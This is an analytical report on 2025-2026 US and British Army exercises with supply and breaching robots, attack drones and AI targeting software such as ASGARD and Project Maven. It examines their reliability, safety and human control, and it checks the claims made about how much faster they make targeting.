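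Automatic return would help, but it can also fail. On January 31, 2017, the Army lost contact with a Shadow reconnaissance drone during training in southern Arizona. A hiker found it ten days later in a tree in Colorado, about 600 miles away, although its normal range was 77 miles, according to Fortune (2017). These drones usually circle until the link returns. The Army did not explain what had happened, and the newspaper Stars and Stripes guessed that the emergency system had failed. A ground robot that drove off by mistake would not travel as far, but it might encounter more people.

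In the heat, the tablet's screen turned off or showed errors, and Alcantar fixed this by putting it on ice for a few seconds. That is reasonable in an exercise with ice at hand, but a patrol without ice would have to find shade and wait, with the robot standing in the open. Until the tablet recovered, the operator could not see where the robot was going or steer it. The soldiers did not say whether NOMAD stops by itself when the tablet fails, which matters a good deal if it is moving towards people.

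The last fault was in the trailer that the Army supplied for moving NOMAD. Its ramps wore out with use, and one broke, tipping the robot onto its side. The soldiers righted it without damage and became more careful. Nobody reported an injury, but people standing beside a vehicle on a broken ramp can easily get a foot or a hand under it. If both ramps had failed, the unit might have had no way to load or unload the robot.

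NOMAD's makers had promised more than the soldiers described. In September 2025 the software company Scout AI announced that its self-driving system would control the robot, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Scout AI Partners with Hendrick Motorsports Technical Solutions on NOMAD* (2025). Defense and Munitions reported the company's claim that the software would let NOMAD drive itself beyond the operator's line of sight and follow a soldier at a safe distance. Either ability would make a 200-metre link less limiting. The soldiers talked only about driving by tablet, so the robots at Fort Irwin may not have carried the software, and the soldiers' experience neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

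### Archer, Bolt-M and Rogue 1

The Bulgarian site Fakti.bg attributes a gloomy account of the drones at Capstone 6 to the Wall Street Journal, but the only source it lists is DefenseScoop, a news site whose reporters spent four days at the exercise. DefenseScoop conducted the interviews with the soldiers.

Scouts and infantry flew three types of drone. The Neros Archer is a small drone that a soldier flies while wearing video goggles. Anduril's Bolt-M carries a warhead and explodes when its operator sends it into a target. Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 can watch or attack, and one of its fragmentation rounds can be launched without destroying the drone. Some of the drones could track a target automatically or fly back if they lost their connection.

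The small drones were clearly useful. First Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair's platoon had lost two of its armoured vehicles by the end of the first day of the exercise and was hiding in a valley with the last one. His soldiers set up a drone in a corner and used it to score simulated kills on passing enemy vehicles without showing themselves. Other scouts said they had to get out and walk ahead of their vehicles less often, which is very close to what the Army means by letting machines make first contact.

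The drones flew much shorter distances than advertised. Anduril gives the Bolt-M a range of more than 12 miles, but Sergeant Ramontez Bennett had never flown it even half that far. The division's other aircraft needed the same airspace, so soldiers had only short periods in which to fly and chose to make more flights over shorter distances. Wind, ridges and competing radio signals also shortened the range. The shorter flights therefore do not show that the advertised figure is false. A commander planning a mission would be wise to use the distance his soldiers have flown, although this puts the launch team several miles closer to the enemy than the advertised range would require.

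Video links broke up behind ridges. The Archer's operators extended its range with an antenna on a tripod, and Specialist Christopher Frank said they had not had a crash at Fort Irwin since they began using it. They placed it some way from their own position because an antenna can attract fire. When the drone still flew out of range, a scout had to guide it by eye, and soldiers sometimes carried the antenna up a hill to get the picture back. Frank admitted that this "might not be the smartest thing", since it could reveal soldiers whom the drone had allowed to stay hidden, but they did it anyway when they wanted to hit a target.

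The mock enemy also used jammers. Soldiers flew their drones higher until the picture cleared, which may not work against the heavier jamming of a real war. People on the ground are also harder to tell apart from higher up.

Heat affected the Bolt-M most. Bennett said it would overheat if it hovered too long while he searched for targets, so he had to keep it moving. Anduril had given the soldiers a "cheat sheet" for when this happened. Overheating is a reliability problem, but it can also become a safety problem. An operator who is unsure whether the figures below are enemy soldiers should keep looking, and the risk of overheating put pressure on him to decide sooner. Bennett also wanted better optics. Anduril replied that good sensors are often heavy or expensive, and that it had designed the Bolt-M as an expendable weapon.

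The Perimeter 8, a larger drone with a hybrid engine and a better, water-based cooling system, worked day and night in the same desert, according to the squadron's commander. Elsewhere, soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in icy water over hot equipment.

Soldiers also have to carry the drones and their equipment. The Bolt-M weighs between 13 and 16.8 pounds, depending on the warhead, and its ground control station adds another 4.4. Teledyne's recommended load for the Rogue 1, with two aircraft, a controller, a spare battery and an antenna, weighs about 30 pounds. On their first day, the scouts tried to take the Archer's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post. "Everyone was drained," Frank said. They settled on two batteries and left the case behind, which made the climb possible but allowed far fewer flights.

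They also considered leaving a marksman's rifle behind, since the drone could do some of the same work from 4 kilometres away. This would be a good trade on a cool, still day. But if the drone overheated or lost its link, the team would have neither, despite being close enough to the enemy to need one.

Soldiers and manufacturers sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. Corporal Emiliano Lopez said the Rogue 1 took up to ten minutes to assemble and take down and had a 30-second buffer. Teledyne's spokesman, Joe Ailinger, called the reported delay "suspect" and wondered what this user's problem had been. If Lopez meant that the picture was 30 seconds old, a person walking at an ordinary pace would have moved about 40 metres since it was captured, and a vehicle at 30 km/h would have moved 250 metres.

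The Army had kept the manufacturers out of the training area so that its soldiers would fight without their help. This was realistic, but it meant no engineer was with Lopez to check whether he had a faulty drone, a wrong setting or a bad link. Ailinger added that the company had had very little time to train the operators. He had an interest in saying so, but DefenseScoop's reporter also saw soldiers still learning to use the equipment during the fighting. Poor training does not excuse a machine's failures, because soldiers who use it in a war may be no better trained.

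Both Anduril and Teledyne stressed human control when DefenseScoop asked them about targeting. The military required a human in the loop for the Bolt-M, meaning a person had to take part in every decision involving AI. The soldiers thought the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" made no practical difference. They identified a target on the video, then decided whether it was worth a drone. For Bennett, human control meant one soldier making that decision with a modest camera and an overheating aircraft that could strike only once. If he used his only Bolt-M on a few infantrymen, he explained, he would have nothing left for the armoured vehicle that might come next.

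### What thirteen runs can show

Alcantar's 12 or 13 uses sound like a fair trial, and soldiers who liked the robot after that many runs have good reason to. But so few runs are a poor basis for estimating how often it will fail. Two examples show why, using invented percentages rather than figures from NOMAD.

A supply run might have four steps. Soldiers get the robot off its trailer, the operator drives it out, the squad unloads it, and the operator drives it back. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time. The whole run succeeds only if all four do:

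0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Each step succeeds 95% of the time, but only 81% of runs succeed from start to finish, so about one in five fails. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise the 95% figure even though a squad will see failures more often than it suggests. The 81% figure assumes that the steps fail independently. In a desert they may not, since the same heat can ruin both the drive out and the drive back. More than 81% of runs might then succeed overall, but the failures would cluster on the hottest days, when soldiers need water most.

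The other illustration concerns the number of runs. Suppose a robot makes 13 runs and never fails, and call its true chance of failing on any run *p*. The chance of 13 successes in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 13 times. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, set the result equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹³ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.21

A robot that fails on 21% of its runs would still complete 13 runs without a failure about once in twenty times. The perfect record therefore does not rule out a failure rate of up to about 21%. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps 1%, but 13 runs are too few to distinguish the two with much confidence. The robot in the first illustration, which fails on nearly a fifth of its runs, would have about a 7% chance of a perfect record.

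More runs narrow the range, but slowly.

| Runs without a single failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 13 | About 21% |
| 29 | About 10% |
| 59 | About 5% |
| 299 | About 1% |

NOMAD's record was not perfect, but its failure rate is hard to establish because it is unclear which runs should count as failures. If one run in 13 counted, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 32%. When a delivery arrives late because the operator had to cool his tablet, the squad still gets its water, but the control system has failed. The robot that tipped off the ramp may also have completed its run afterwards. A sergeant's recollection, however honest, is no substitute for defining failure before the first run and recording every case, including runs that soldiers called off because the equipment would not start.

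The calculation also holds only if future runs resemble past ones. Even 299 successful runs in the Mojave would provide little evidence of how a robot would perform in mud, snow or a forest, and one robot's record provides little evidence of how the next one built will perform. Soldiers also improve with practice. They took more care after the ramp broke, so the later runs in effect tested a slightly different team.

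Finding a fault takes much less evidence than measuring how often it occurs. One broken ramp is enough to show that the ramp can break. Ten hard days in the desert can therefore reveal what goes wrong with a machine, but they provide little evidence that those faults are rare.

### Finding faults and fixing them

Army leaders more or less gave this answer to the complaints themselves. They said the main purpose was to see how the technology performed in extreme conditions and then use the soldiers' comments to improve it, Dnes.bg reported. According to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, the exercise was meant to find out whether new equipment could withstand real combat operations. On this view, a tablet that overheats in a July trial is a success, because nobody dies and the manufacturer learns of the fault. The argument is good, provided that someone fixes the fault before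 the Army buys the tablets in large numbers.

A spokesperson for the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which had evaluators in the field, told DefenseScoop that manufacturers were fixing software problems and adding capabilities between events, and that soldiers had more capable systems with every exercise. The command compares soldiers' complaints with digital logs to find out why something failed, which is the right method, but it concentrated on the command network. The statement gives no example of a repaired drone or robot, and software updates alone will not strengthen a ramp or stop a ridge from blocking a radio signal.

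Anduril came closest to making a specific promise. It acknowledged that the Bolt-M overheated and said it was speeding up changes to its procedures, software and cooling. It did not report that the changes were finished or that anyone had flown the improved drone in similar heat.

On August 11, 2026, thirteen days after the exercise ended, the Army chose six companies, including Hendrick, for a project to resupply infantry close to the enemy with robots (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). The Army wants robots that can drive beyond the operator's line of sight and evacuate casualties, and it plans to have a unit assess them in early 2027 before it decides on production. The announcement does not name NOMAD or mention the faults at Fort Irwin, but it is sensible to have soldiers try the robots again before the Army commits to buying them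 in quantity. The quality of the assessment will depend on details the Army has not yet announced, such as the number of runs and what counts as a failed one.

The Army is testing the self-driving software separately. It planned demonstrations for May 2026 to judge how reliable commercial products were on military vehicles, according to its *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*. For a robot with a 200-metre link, that software matters more than a better tablet.

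Peck (2026) reported in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* that in December 2026 the Army was preparing to try supply robots in cold weather next, at Camp Ripley, Minnesota. Batteries lose capacity in the cold, and an operator in thick gloves may have trouble with a touchscreen, so a robot with every desert fault fixed could still fail there in new ways.

A US cavalry regiment in Germany has already received three of 26 planned Stoats, electric supply robots from another manufacturer, according to Newmoney's *Με αυτονομία έως 96 χιλιόμετρα το ηλεκτρικό ρομπότ που δοκιμάζουν οι ΗΠΑ*. In one exercise, a soldier used a Stoat to move mortars about eight kilometres at night over rough ground. In another, an operator steered one by remote control to bring a casualty out of a trench. Starting with three robots allows the regiment to learn from them before the rest arrive,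 which is more cautious than equipping everybody at once.

The command network spread faster, and III Armored Corps began receiving a basic version nearly two months after the Army tested it in the desert, DefenseScoop reported. When the exercise ended, the evaluators were still working on their results for the network and had none to share.

Scouts at Fort Irwin learned how many batteries to take up a hill, where to put an antenna and when to bring down a hot drone. These were some of the most useful lessons from Fort Irwin, but no log recorded them. Less than a week after the scouts' commander spoke to reporters there, their squadron held its final formation before the Army disbanded it. A spokesman said that observers had written the lessons down for senior leaders, but it is unclear whether they will reach the next unit to carry an Archer up a mountain.

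## A US Army assault exercise: drones and robots ahead of the infantry

The ground robot at Fort Irwin carried supplies. Three months earlier, in April 2026, soldiers from the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division sent two ground robots loaded with explosives into mines and wire at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The robots went in after a strike by attack drones and before any rifleman moved. The brigade was at the Joint Readiness Training Center, where the Army certifies that units are ready to deploy.

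The soldiers were practising a breach, which means opening a way through an obstacle while defenders fire on it. Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, called this "the most dangerous point in a fight for an infantry battalion" in Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026). Engineers often do the work by hand, crawling up to the wire with a grappling hook or a Bangalore torpedo, a long explosive tube they push underneath it. Bell told one of his company commanders to use robots instead, and to make sure no defenders were still shooting by the time the riflemen arrived.

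### Thirty-five drones and two ground robots

Bell described the breach to reporters in June, and Wright (2026) published the transcript as *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*. The table follows his order of events and adds details he gave to Breaking Defense.

| Task | Machines |
|---|---|
| Strike jammers, sensors and other key targets | One carrier drone with two small attack drones |
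| Strike bunkers, machine guns and fighting positions | 25 small attack drones, in five waves of five |
| Hide the breach point with smoke | One reconnaissance drone |
| Cut the wire | Two small attack drones |
| Clear the mines and the remaining wire | Two ground robots, each with a 28-pound charge |

Reports of the exercise give both 25 and 35 drones. Both numbers come from Bell, who used 25 attack drones in the main strike and 35 drones altogether. The table accounts for only 31, so he left out four, perhaps other carriers or drones that kept watch. Accounts of the smoke also differ, with Breaking Defense reporting that some of the five waves dropped smoke.

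Each drone had its own operator, and soldiers set off the ground robots' charges remotely. Bell said his soldiers needed to practise "how we drive them", which suggests they steered the ground robots too. People therefore made most of the decisions.

The brigade had drones that could finish an attack by themselves. During earlier training in Kentucky, operators had lost contact with drones that flew behind trees, so the division worked with MIT Lincoln Laboratory to add terminal guidance. The operator selects a target, the drone locks onto it, and software flies the last stretch. Without a link, the operator can't call off the attack if a friendly soldier or a civilian comes into view. Bell did not say whether the drones in the breach used this guidance.

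Bell said the whole breach cost less than three barrages from 155 mm howitzers. He gave no dollar figure and did not say how many shells he counted in a barrage, so the comparison is hard to check. The small drones cost the division about $750 each without extras such as terminal guidance, so the 29 in the table would cost just under $22,000. It is unclear whether Bell included the larger drones and the ground robots, or whether the ground robots survived their own charges. But the comparison may understate the robots' value, because three barrages might have silenced the defenders, but engineers would probably still have had to clear the mines and wire.

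Labor is a constraint as well as price. Bell estimated that a brigade in sustained combat would need 1,000 to 1,500 drones a week. A soldier can build about two a day, so meeting even the lower figure would take about 70 soldiers building drones seven days a week.

Sources also disagree about what the two ground robots were. Army Times' *101st soldiers use drones to drop grappling hooks breach razor wire* (2026) identifies them as Hunter Wolves, the Army's load carriers. In *101st Rakkasans Conduct Live Fire with Unmanned Systems at JRTC*, the Army's photographer, Veravazquez (2026), listed the systems that soldiers were preparing for a live-fire exercise on April 20. The only ground robot on the list was the FireAnt, made by Swarmbotics AI. When a reporter asked Bell how he had used the Hunter Wolf, he talked about guarding howitzers and did not mention the breach. The two robots therefore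 seem more likely to have been FireAnts, though this is unconfirmed.

### Nobody in the trench

The breach took place during live-fire exercises at the end of the rotation. Because these used real explosives, nobody could be in the trench. There were therefore no defenders to shoot at a drone, move to another position or fire on a robot stuck in the wire. The company also knew what it would attack and had practised with its machines beforehand.

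Even so, the exercise showed that one rifle company can use three dozen drones and two ground robots in the right order. This is hard because smoke that hides a robot from the defenders can also hide the ground from the robot's driver, and smoke that comes too early can hide targets from the drones still looking for them. The charges also opened the obstacle without an engineer having to crawl up to it.

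Bell judged the breach a success partly because "every target had been struck". That is a fair measure on a range, but hitting a bunker does not always kill the people inside, and a single surviving machine gun would have made the breach contested. No soldiers or robots came under fire, so the exercise provided no evidence about losses. The verdict also came from the brigade that carried out the breach. Bell did acknowledge some of the faults, telling Breaking Defense that the ground robots needed to be sturdier to avoid getting stuck on different kinds of terrain.

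The rotation also included a robotic breach against defenders who fought back, and it failed. Geronimo, the unit that plays the enemy at Fort Polk, attacked Bell's brigade. The brigade had finished its defensive plan 72 hours ahead, which left time to build every planned obstacle and add more. Its electronic warfare teams also picked up signals that showed where Geronimo was dropping off its robots. According to Bell, Geronimo tried to get through with the robots and the defence held. He did not explain why the attempt failed, and the robots may have had little to do with it. It is still the more informative of the two breaches, because the defenders could respond.

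Other defenders at Fort Polk had already planned a response in March, when soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division intended to use drones to destroy the attackers' mine-clearing charges from a distance, according to Axios' *Inside the 82nd Airborne's machine-fueled fight* (2026). Defenders would presumably target a ground robot carrying a charge in the same way. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (2026) reports that engineers testing breaching vehicles at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that August brought a truck-mounted gun turret to protect the vehicles from small drones. The turret may help, but the engineers would then depend on another machine working.

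### Sorting 25,000 reports

During ten days in the field, the drones' sensors generated more than 25,000 sighting reports, about one every 35 seconds. Bell's intelligence staff sorted them with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Each section of his staff had built its own bot over the previous year and given it Army doctrine and the brigade's procedures.

Bell found the models useful for analysing a mission, looking for weaknesses in a plan and writing orders. Within half an hour of receiving an order from the division, the staff could send its battalions a first warning of what was coming. Officers spent some of the time they saved on wargaming, which averaged a little over four hours.

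He did not let the models write the commander's intent, which states the mission's purpose, because he considered that his own responsibility. The staff also didn't use them to develop courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. He said language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". An attack plan depends on details such as whether a ridge hides a road, and a model might write a fluent order to attack across ground that troops cannot cross.

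This was an experienced officer's judgement, not a test result. Bell did not name the models or describe a trial in which officers and models planned the same attack, and later models may do better. The staff also used models to look for weaknesses in plans, but a model that cannot judge terrain will probably miss weaknesses that come from terrain.

Sorting reports has risks too, though it seems safer than planning. The software could count one enemy vehicle twice or drop the only report of a friendly patrol, leaving the commander to decide based on wrong information. Bell did not report an error rate. Checking a random sample of the 25,000 reports against the drones' video would have provided an estimate.

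The brigade also used target recognition software on its medium-range drones. In some cases, less than a minute passed between identifying a target and firing a mortar round at it. Bell wanted his soldiers to be that fast every time. He did not describe what anyone checked during that minute.

### From load carrier to gun mount

According to Tricomo (2024), in *Army Announces Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport Inc. II Contract Awards*, the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport programme, which produced the Hunter Wolf, began as a way to field existing vehicles quickly. The first version has eight wheels, supplies electric power and is steered by radio. It went mainly to infantry brigades, bomb-disposal units and the brigades that advise foreign armies.

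The Army wants the second version to carry 2,000 pounds, twice as much as the first. In September 2024 it paid American Rheinmetall Vehicles and HDT, the Hunter Wolf's maker, a combined $22 million for eight prototypes each. It planned to award a production contract late in fiscal year 2027 and to buy up to 2,195 vehicles. Soldiers who used the first version asked for less noise, more power for drones and radios, and better reliability. Army Reserve researchers collected more comments from users between May and October 2025, as An (2026) reports in *Army Reserve researchers conduct comprehensive study to shape next generation robotic mule*.

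None of the improvements Tricomo lists concerns a weapon, but by April 2026 an artillery battery at Fort Polk was using Hunter Wolves to carry equipment and to mount guns. *101st Airborne Division (Air Assault) Soldiers utilize Hunter Wolf UGV for logistics* (Diallo, 2026) shows the battery's soldiers using one to move equipment cases over rough ground on April 13. *101st uses Hunter Wolf w/ remote operated .50-caliber machine gun at JRTC* (Hewitt, 2026), filmed the same day, shows a Hunter Wolf from the same battery swinging a heavy machine gun across the ground it was guarding. The armed vehicle also carried an EchoShield radar, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Tests Armed Hunter Wolf UGV To Shape Future Frontline Logistics* (2026).

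Bell used the armed robot mainly to protect his howitzers, because he expected Geronimo to hunt for them. It covered ground where he had no soldiers, which freed men to join the attack. He praised its sensors, which worked in all weather. He did not report how often the gun fired or whether it hit anything.

Arming a load carrier is also cheaper than building a fighting robot from scratch. The Army was developing one, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, but dropped it after choosing a winning design. An Army source complained to Breaking Defense about the price, almost $3 million per vehicle.

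### When a carrier is armed

A soldier can walk up to a supply robot at almost any time to unload it or push it out of a ditch. Mounting a weapon on the same vehicle makes each of these actions more dangerous. Bell did not describe the safety rules his soldiers followed. The table shows the general problem.

| | Supplies | Machine gun | Breaching charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area to keep clear | The robot's path | Everywhere the gun can point and reach | A circle that moves with the robot |
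| If the link fails | The robot can usually stop or return | The gun must stop firing and stay safe | The robot should not bring a live charge back to its own side |
| Recovery | Drive it or tow it | Make the gun safe before anyone approaches | Specialists make the charge safe or destroy it in place |
| Decisions that need a named person | Where it goes | Loading and opening fire | Arming and detonating |

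If soldiers arm the charge before the robot leaves, a rollover or a mistaken command could kill the people around it. Arming it by radio once the robot is well ahead is safer, but the radio may fail at that point and leave the soldiers unsure whether the charge is live. Disarming poses a similar problem, because an unused charge has to come back past friendly troops or stay where it is.

A soldier also has to reload the machine gun and clear its stoppages while standing beside it, and another soldier controls the gun from a screen. The operator may not be able to see people close to the vehicle. A physical switch on the robot that cuts power to the gun would protect the soldier reloading it better than a radio call.

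The area around the gun was a particular problem for this brigade because its companies moved without using their radios, to avoid detection. Bell accepted that a company might be out of contact for up to eight hours. One battalion slipped 17 kilometres around Geronimo this way. A gunner watching a radar screen beside the howitzers might see people approaching from a direction where he expected no friendly troops. Radar can show that something is moving, but usually not which side it is on. An agreed route for returning patrols would reduce the danger if they kept to it in the dark.

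Automatic return would have helped at Fort Irwin, where soldiers had to fetch the supply robot after it lost its link, but it could be disastrous on a robot carrying a 28-pound charge. The sensible setting therefore depends on the robot's load, and a unit that swaps loads has to remember to change it. Someone could easily forget when Hunter Wolves in the same battery carry cases and a gun on the same day.

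Authority to fire was also unclear at Fort Polk. The machine gun was remotely operated, so a soldier presumably pulled the trigger, but Hewitt and Bell did not identify who could decide to open fire. It might have been the battery commander, a sergeant or the gunner himself. A robot's driver is poorly placed to decide alone when to detonate an explosive charge, because he knows where the robot is but needs someone else to confirm that the nearest squad has taken cover.

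Units may need a lot of preparation for even one test, while a company in combat would have only hours to prepare. According to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers test drone-delivered breach capability* (2026), engineers from Oregon used a drone in June 2026 to deliver a live Bangalore torpedo to a wire obstacle in Idaho, after their battalion's drone group had spent months planning it.

### Sending robots before engineers

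A strong argument for the robots is that an engineer does not have to crawl towards the wire under fire if a machine can blow it up. Hamilton (2025), writing as an Army captain, argued for investment in such machines in *How autonomous tech can make combat engineering safer*. At a live-fire exercise in March, the 101st sent a drone to breach before it sent an engineer, according to the U.S. Army's *101st Airborne Division tests next-gen drones* (2026). After the August trials at Fort Bragg, the Army went further and claimed that robots could take on some of the riskiest engineering tasks "without risking human lives".

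That claim holds only when the robots succeed. Suppose a ground robot gets stuck halfway through the wire with its charge unexploded. The engineers now have to deal with a live charge as well as the mines and wire, and the robot may be blocking the only gap. The defenders know where the attack is coming, and the smoke is thinning. If the second robot was meant to use the same path, it may be stuck as well.

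This is a serious objection, but human engineers can fail too. If an engineer is shot beside the wire, the obstacle also stays uncleared, and his friends will risk their lives to bring him back. If a robot fails, the commander can call off the attack without having lost anyone at the wire. The case for using robots is therefore stronger, as long as trained engineers stand ready to take over.

A little arithmetic shows how reliable the robots need to be. Suppose an ordinary breach by engineers costs *M* casualties on average, while a breach by engineers after the robots have failed costs *F*. The robots fail with probability *q*, and nobody is hurt when they succeed. Sending robots first then costs *q* × *F* casualties on average, which is better than sending engineers first whenever:

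*q* < *M* / *F*

If an ordinary breach results in four casualties and a breach after a robot failure results in eight, robots are worth sending first when they fail less than half the time. If a breach after a robot failure results in twenty casualties, they must fail less than 20% of the time. These figures are invented, and there are no real ones from the exercise. The formula also assumes that the engineers always go in after a failure. If the commander can call off the attack instead, the robots can be less reliable and still reduce casualties.

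The value of *F* depends heavily on training. If engineers stop practising with hooks and explosives because robots normally do the job, more soldiers will die when a robot fails. Bell's brigade guarded against this dependence by running its first live-fire drills without digital systems. Soldiers also need practice with the robots. In the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*, an engineer at Fort Hood, Texas, where vehicles drove themselves for most of a training event, insisted that soldiers practise repeatedly before combat, because those who have never used a tool "won't be effective with it".

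Fort Polk would be a good place to collect the missing data, since Geronimo already fights back and tries robotic breaches of its own. Some companies could send robots first and others could send engineers, against the same obstacle and defenders. Observers would record whether each attempt opened a path, how long it took, how many soldiers had to go forward and how many of those soldiers the observers judged hit. They would need to include every attempt in which a robot failed, even when soldiers had to make the robot safe or drag it out of the way. Simulated casualties would only be estimates, but the army could compare them with losses in Ukraine's real robot assaults. The observers should also count the attacks that commanders called off after a robot failed, because calling them off may have spared the engineers a worse second attempt.

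## British and US exercises: robots and drones linked to AI targeting software

The language models at Fort Polk sorted reports but did not choose what to attack. In Kenya and Morocco in 2026, British and American soldiers practised with software that comes closer to choosing, because it picks out possible targets or ranks them for a commander. Each exercise led to a striking claim about speed, but neither claim included an error rate. Faster targeting is an improvement only if the people involved can still catch the software's mistakes.

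### Two Gereons in Kenya

The Gereon is a compact tracked robot from ARX Robotics, a German company with a British branch. ASGARD is the British Army's digital targeting network, which links sensors, headquarters and weapons. In November 2026, ARX announced that it was the first company to connect a ground robot to ASGARD (West, 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network*). The company had sent two Gereons to Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya, where they worked with soldiers of 4 Brigade. According to ARX, the system identified targets and sent the information to the network. One battalion used a Gereon to keep watch over a key supply route.

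Accounts of the exercise are vague about what the robots sent. UA.News' *ARX Robotics integrates ground robot into British Army network* refers only to data from their sensors, which could mean video, coordinates or a label such as "armoured vehicle". Officers can check the software's label against video, but if they receive only a label and a map reference, they have to trust both.

In the 2025 exercise, Scottish infantry playing the enemy used a Gereon to find an armoured vehicle, according to Soldier's *UGVs put to the test*. The vehicle was an imitation. Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm* reports that the exercise headquarters received its coordinates and attacked it with an HX-2, a loitering munition made by Helsing. *Unbemannte Systeme im Aufklärungs- & Wirkverbund*, which promotes ground robots and is in the Bundestag lobby register, calls this arrangement "man-in-the-loop". The accounts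 of the 2026 exercise don't mention a strike or who would have approved one.

Before anyone makes a decision, ASGARD's software identifies targets using data from "any sensor", whether a drone, a radar or a human eye, then ranks them and suggests weapons, according to *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan, 2025). An officer may therefore start with an object that is already labelled, ranked and matched to a suggested weapon, rather than with an unlabelled picture, but can still reject all three.

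For now, a human remains in the loop. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* reports that officials have suggested this could change, and cites an i Paper report that the system could technically run without human oversight. Drone Wars UK campaigns against such weapons, so it has a reason to stress the possibility. The Ministry of Defence maintains that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". In January 2026 it named 26 firms that will develop software for the "Decide" part of the cycle over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). This software supports decisions, and the contracts don't by themselves take the decision away from an officer.

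ARX also says that an earlier exercise in Estonia showed a Gereon could work up to 20 kilometres ahead of the troops. At Fort Irwin, ridges cut another robot's control link to about 200 metres, so it would be useful to know what link the Gereon used and over what terrain. Distance also makes the robot's reports harder to check, because troops 20 kilometres away can't see whether a reported tank is actually a tractor.

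### Ten times faster than what?

ARX claims that its robots made the British Army's cycle of sensing, deciding and attacking ten times faster. New Atlas' headline, *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, repeats this as fact, but Chip.pl's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej* (2026) points out that the company did not say how it measured the change or give times from before or after it. ARX also did not explain which tasks the AI performed. Brigadier Tom Robinson, who commands 4 Brigade, praised the exercise in ARX's announcement but did not repeat the figure.

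The Army made its own claim in July 2025, more than a year before the Gereons joined the network. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said in a British Army statement, "What took hours, now takes minutes." Rozouvan reports that a senior officer at the same launch told reporters the cycle had fallen from "hours or even days" to "seconds or minutes". These phrases could describe a tenfold speed-up, from two hours to twelve minutes, or one of more than 17,000-fold, from two days to ten seconds.

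The missing baseline also makes it unclear how much the robots contributed. ARX may have compared the robots and ASGARD together with the Army's old methods, in which case the network could account for nearly all of the improvement. If it compared ASGARD with and without the robots, the claim is much more surprising, because the Army says the network had already reduced the time to minutes. A fair test would have the same soldiers look for the same targets with and without the robots, and record any wrong targets as well as the times.

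Other tenfold figures have been given for ASGARD, but none of them supports the company's figure. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'* gives a "tenfold increase in lethality" as an aim for the next ten years. In June 2026 General Walker said that ASGARD would let a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, strike ten times as many targets in a day. He also said that a corps could now plan in one hour instead of 72, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Танк против лошади* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. That last figure is for planning the work of a corps, which is a different task from deciding whether to fire at one vehicle.

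### Three minutes in Morocco

African Lion 2026 was the largest American-led exercise in Africa, with 30 partner nations. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes armed robots in the desert and targeting software in a headquarters hundreds of miles away, but mentions no link between them.

The most visible robot was the ULTRA, a vehicle about five feet tall made by the Seattle company Overland AI. Its operator picks a destination on a laptop, and the vehicle drives itself there, steering round obstacles. It can carry a machine gun, mines and breaching charges. In Morocco it drove itself, but a person fired the gun by remote control. Tim Bishop of Overland AI said it would be technically possible to automate the firing too. That change might look small from outside, since the vehicle and the gun would stay the same.

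Soldiers also flew drones carrying explosives, and a prototype quadcopter carried a nine-millimetre rifle. CBS News does not report who aimed the rifle or whether it fired. On May 4, ground robots moved ahead of American airborne infantry to support a breach, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Uses Ground Robots and Combat Vehicles* (2026). First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one exercise. He probably counted the soldiers who did not have to go forward, but not the people who operated and repaired the robots.

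Officers at the headquarters in Agadir used Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI programme, with software from Palantir. Maven takes in large amounts of battlefield data, looks for patterns and ranks information for commanders, including possible targets. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said of one decision, "Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours." He added, "We did it in three minutes."

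The headquarters made decisions faster, but Leonguerrero did not say which steps sped up. Maven may have saved the time mostly by finding the right reports, by matching a weapon to the target or by sending messages that officers once typed out. Three minutes is 40 to 60 times faster than two or three hours, but the older time is one officer's estimate of what "might have" happened, and equipment and practice had also changed in other ways over the five years.

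At the end of the cycle, an officer approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it. Before approving a target, an officer should be satisfied that the software or analyst has identified it correctly, that attacking it is lawful, and that no friendly troops or civilians are too close. CBS News does not describe what the officer looked at before approving. If the three minutes covered the whole cycle, these checks took less than three minutes.

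Staff could also query Maven in plain English. Sources familiar with the system told CBS News that this interface relied on Claude, a language model from Anthropic, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. This is easier than searching a database, particularly for a tired officer, but as with the sorting at Fort Polk, the model could omit an important report.

One officer at the exercise, who asked CBS News not to name him, said he would never be comfortable handing his decisions to a computer. General Dagvin Anderson, the head of US Africa Command, called the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish". He still thought it would be foolish not to adopt the technology, because America's adversaries would adopt it.

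### One alert in seven

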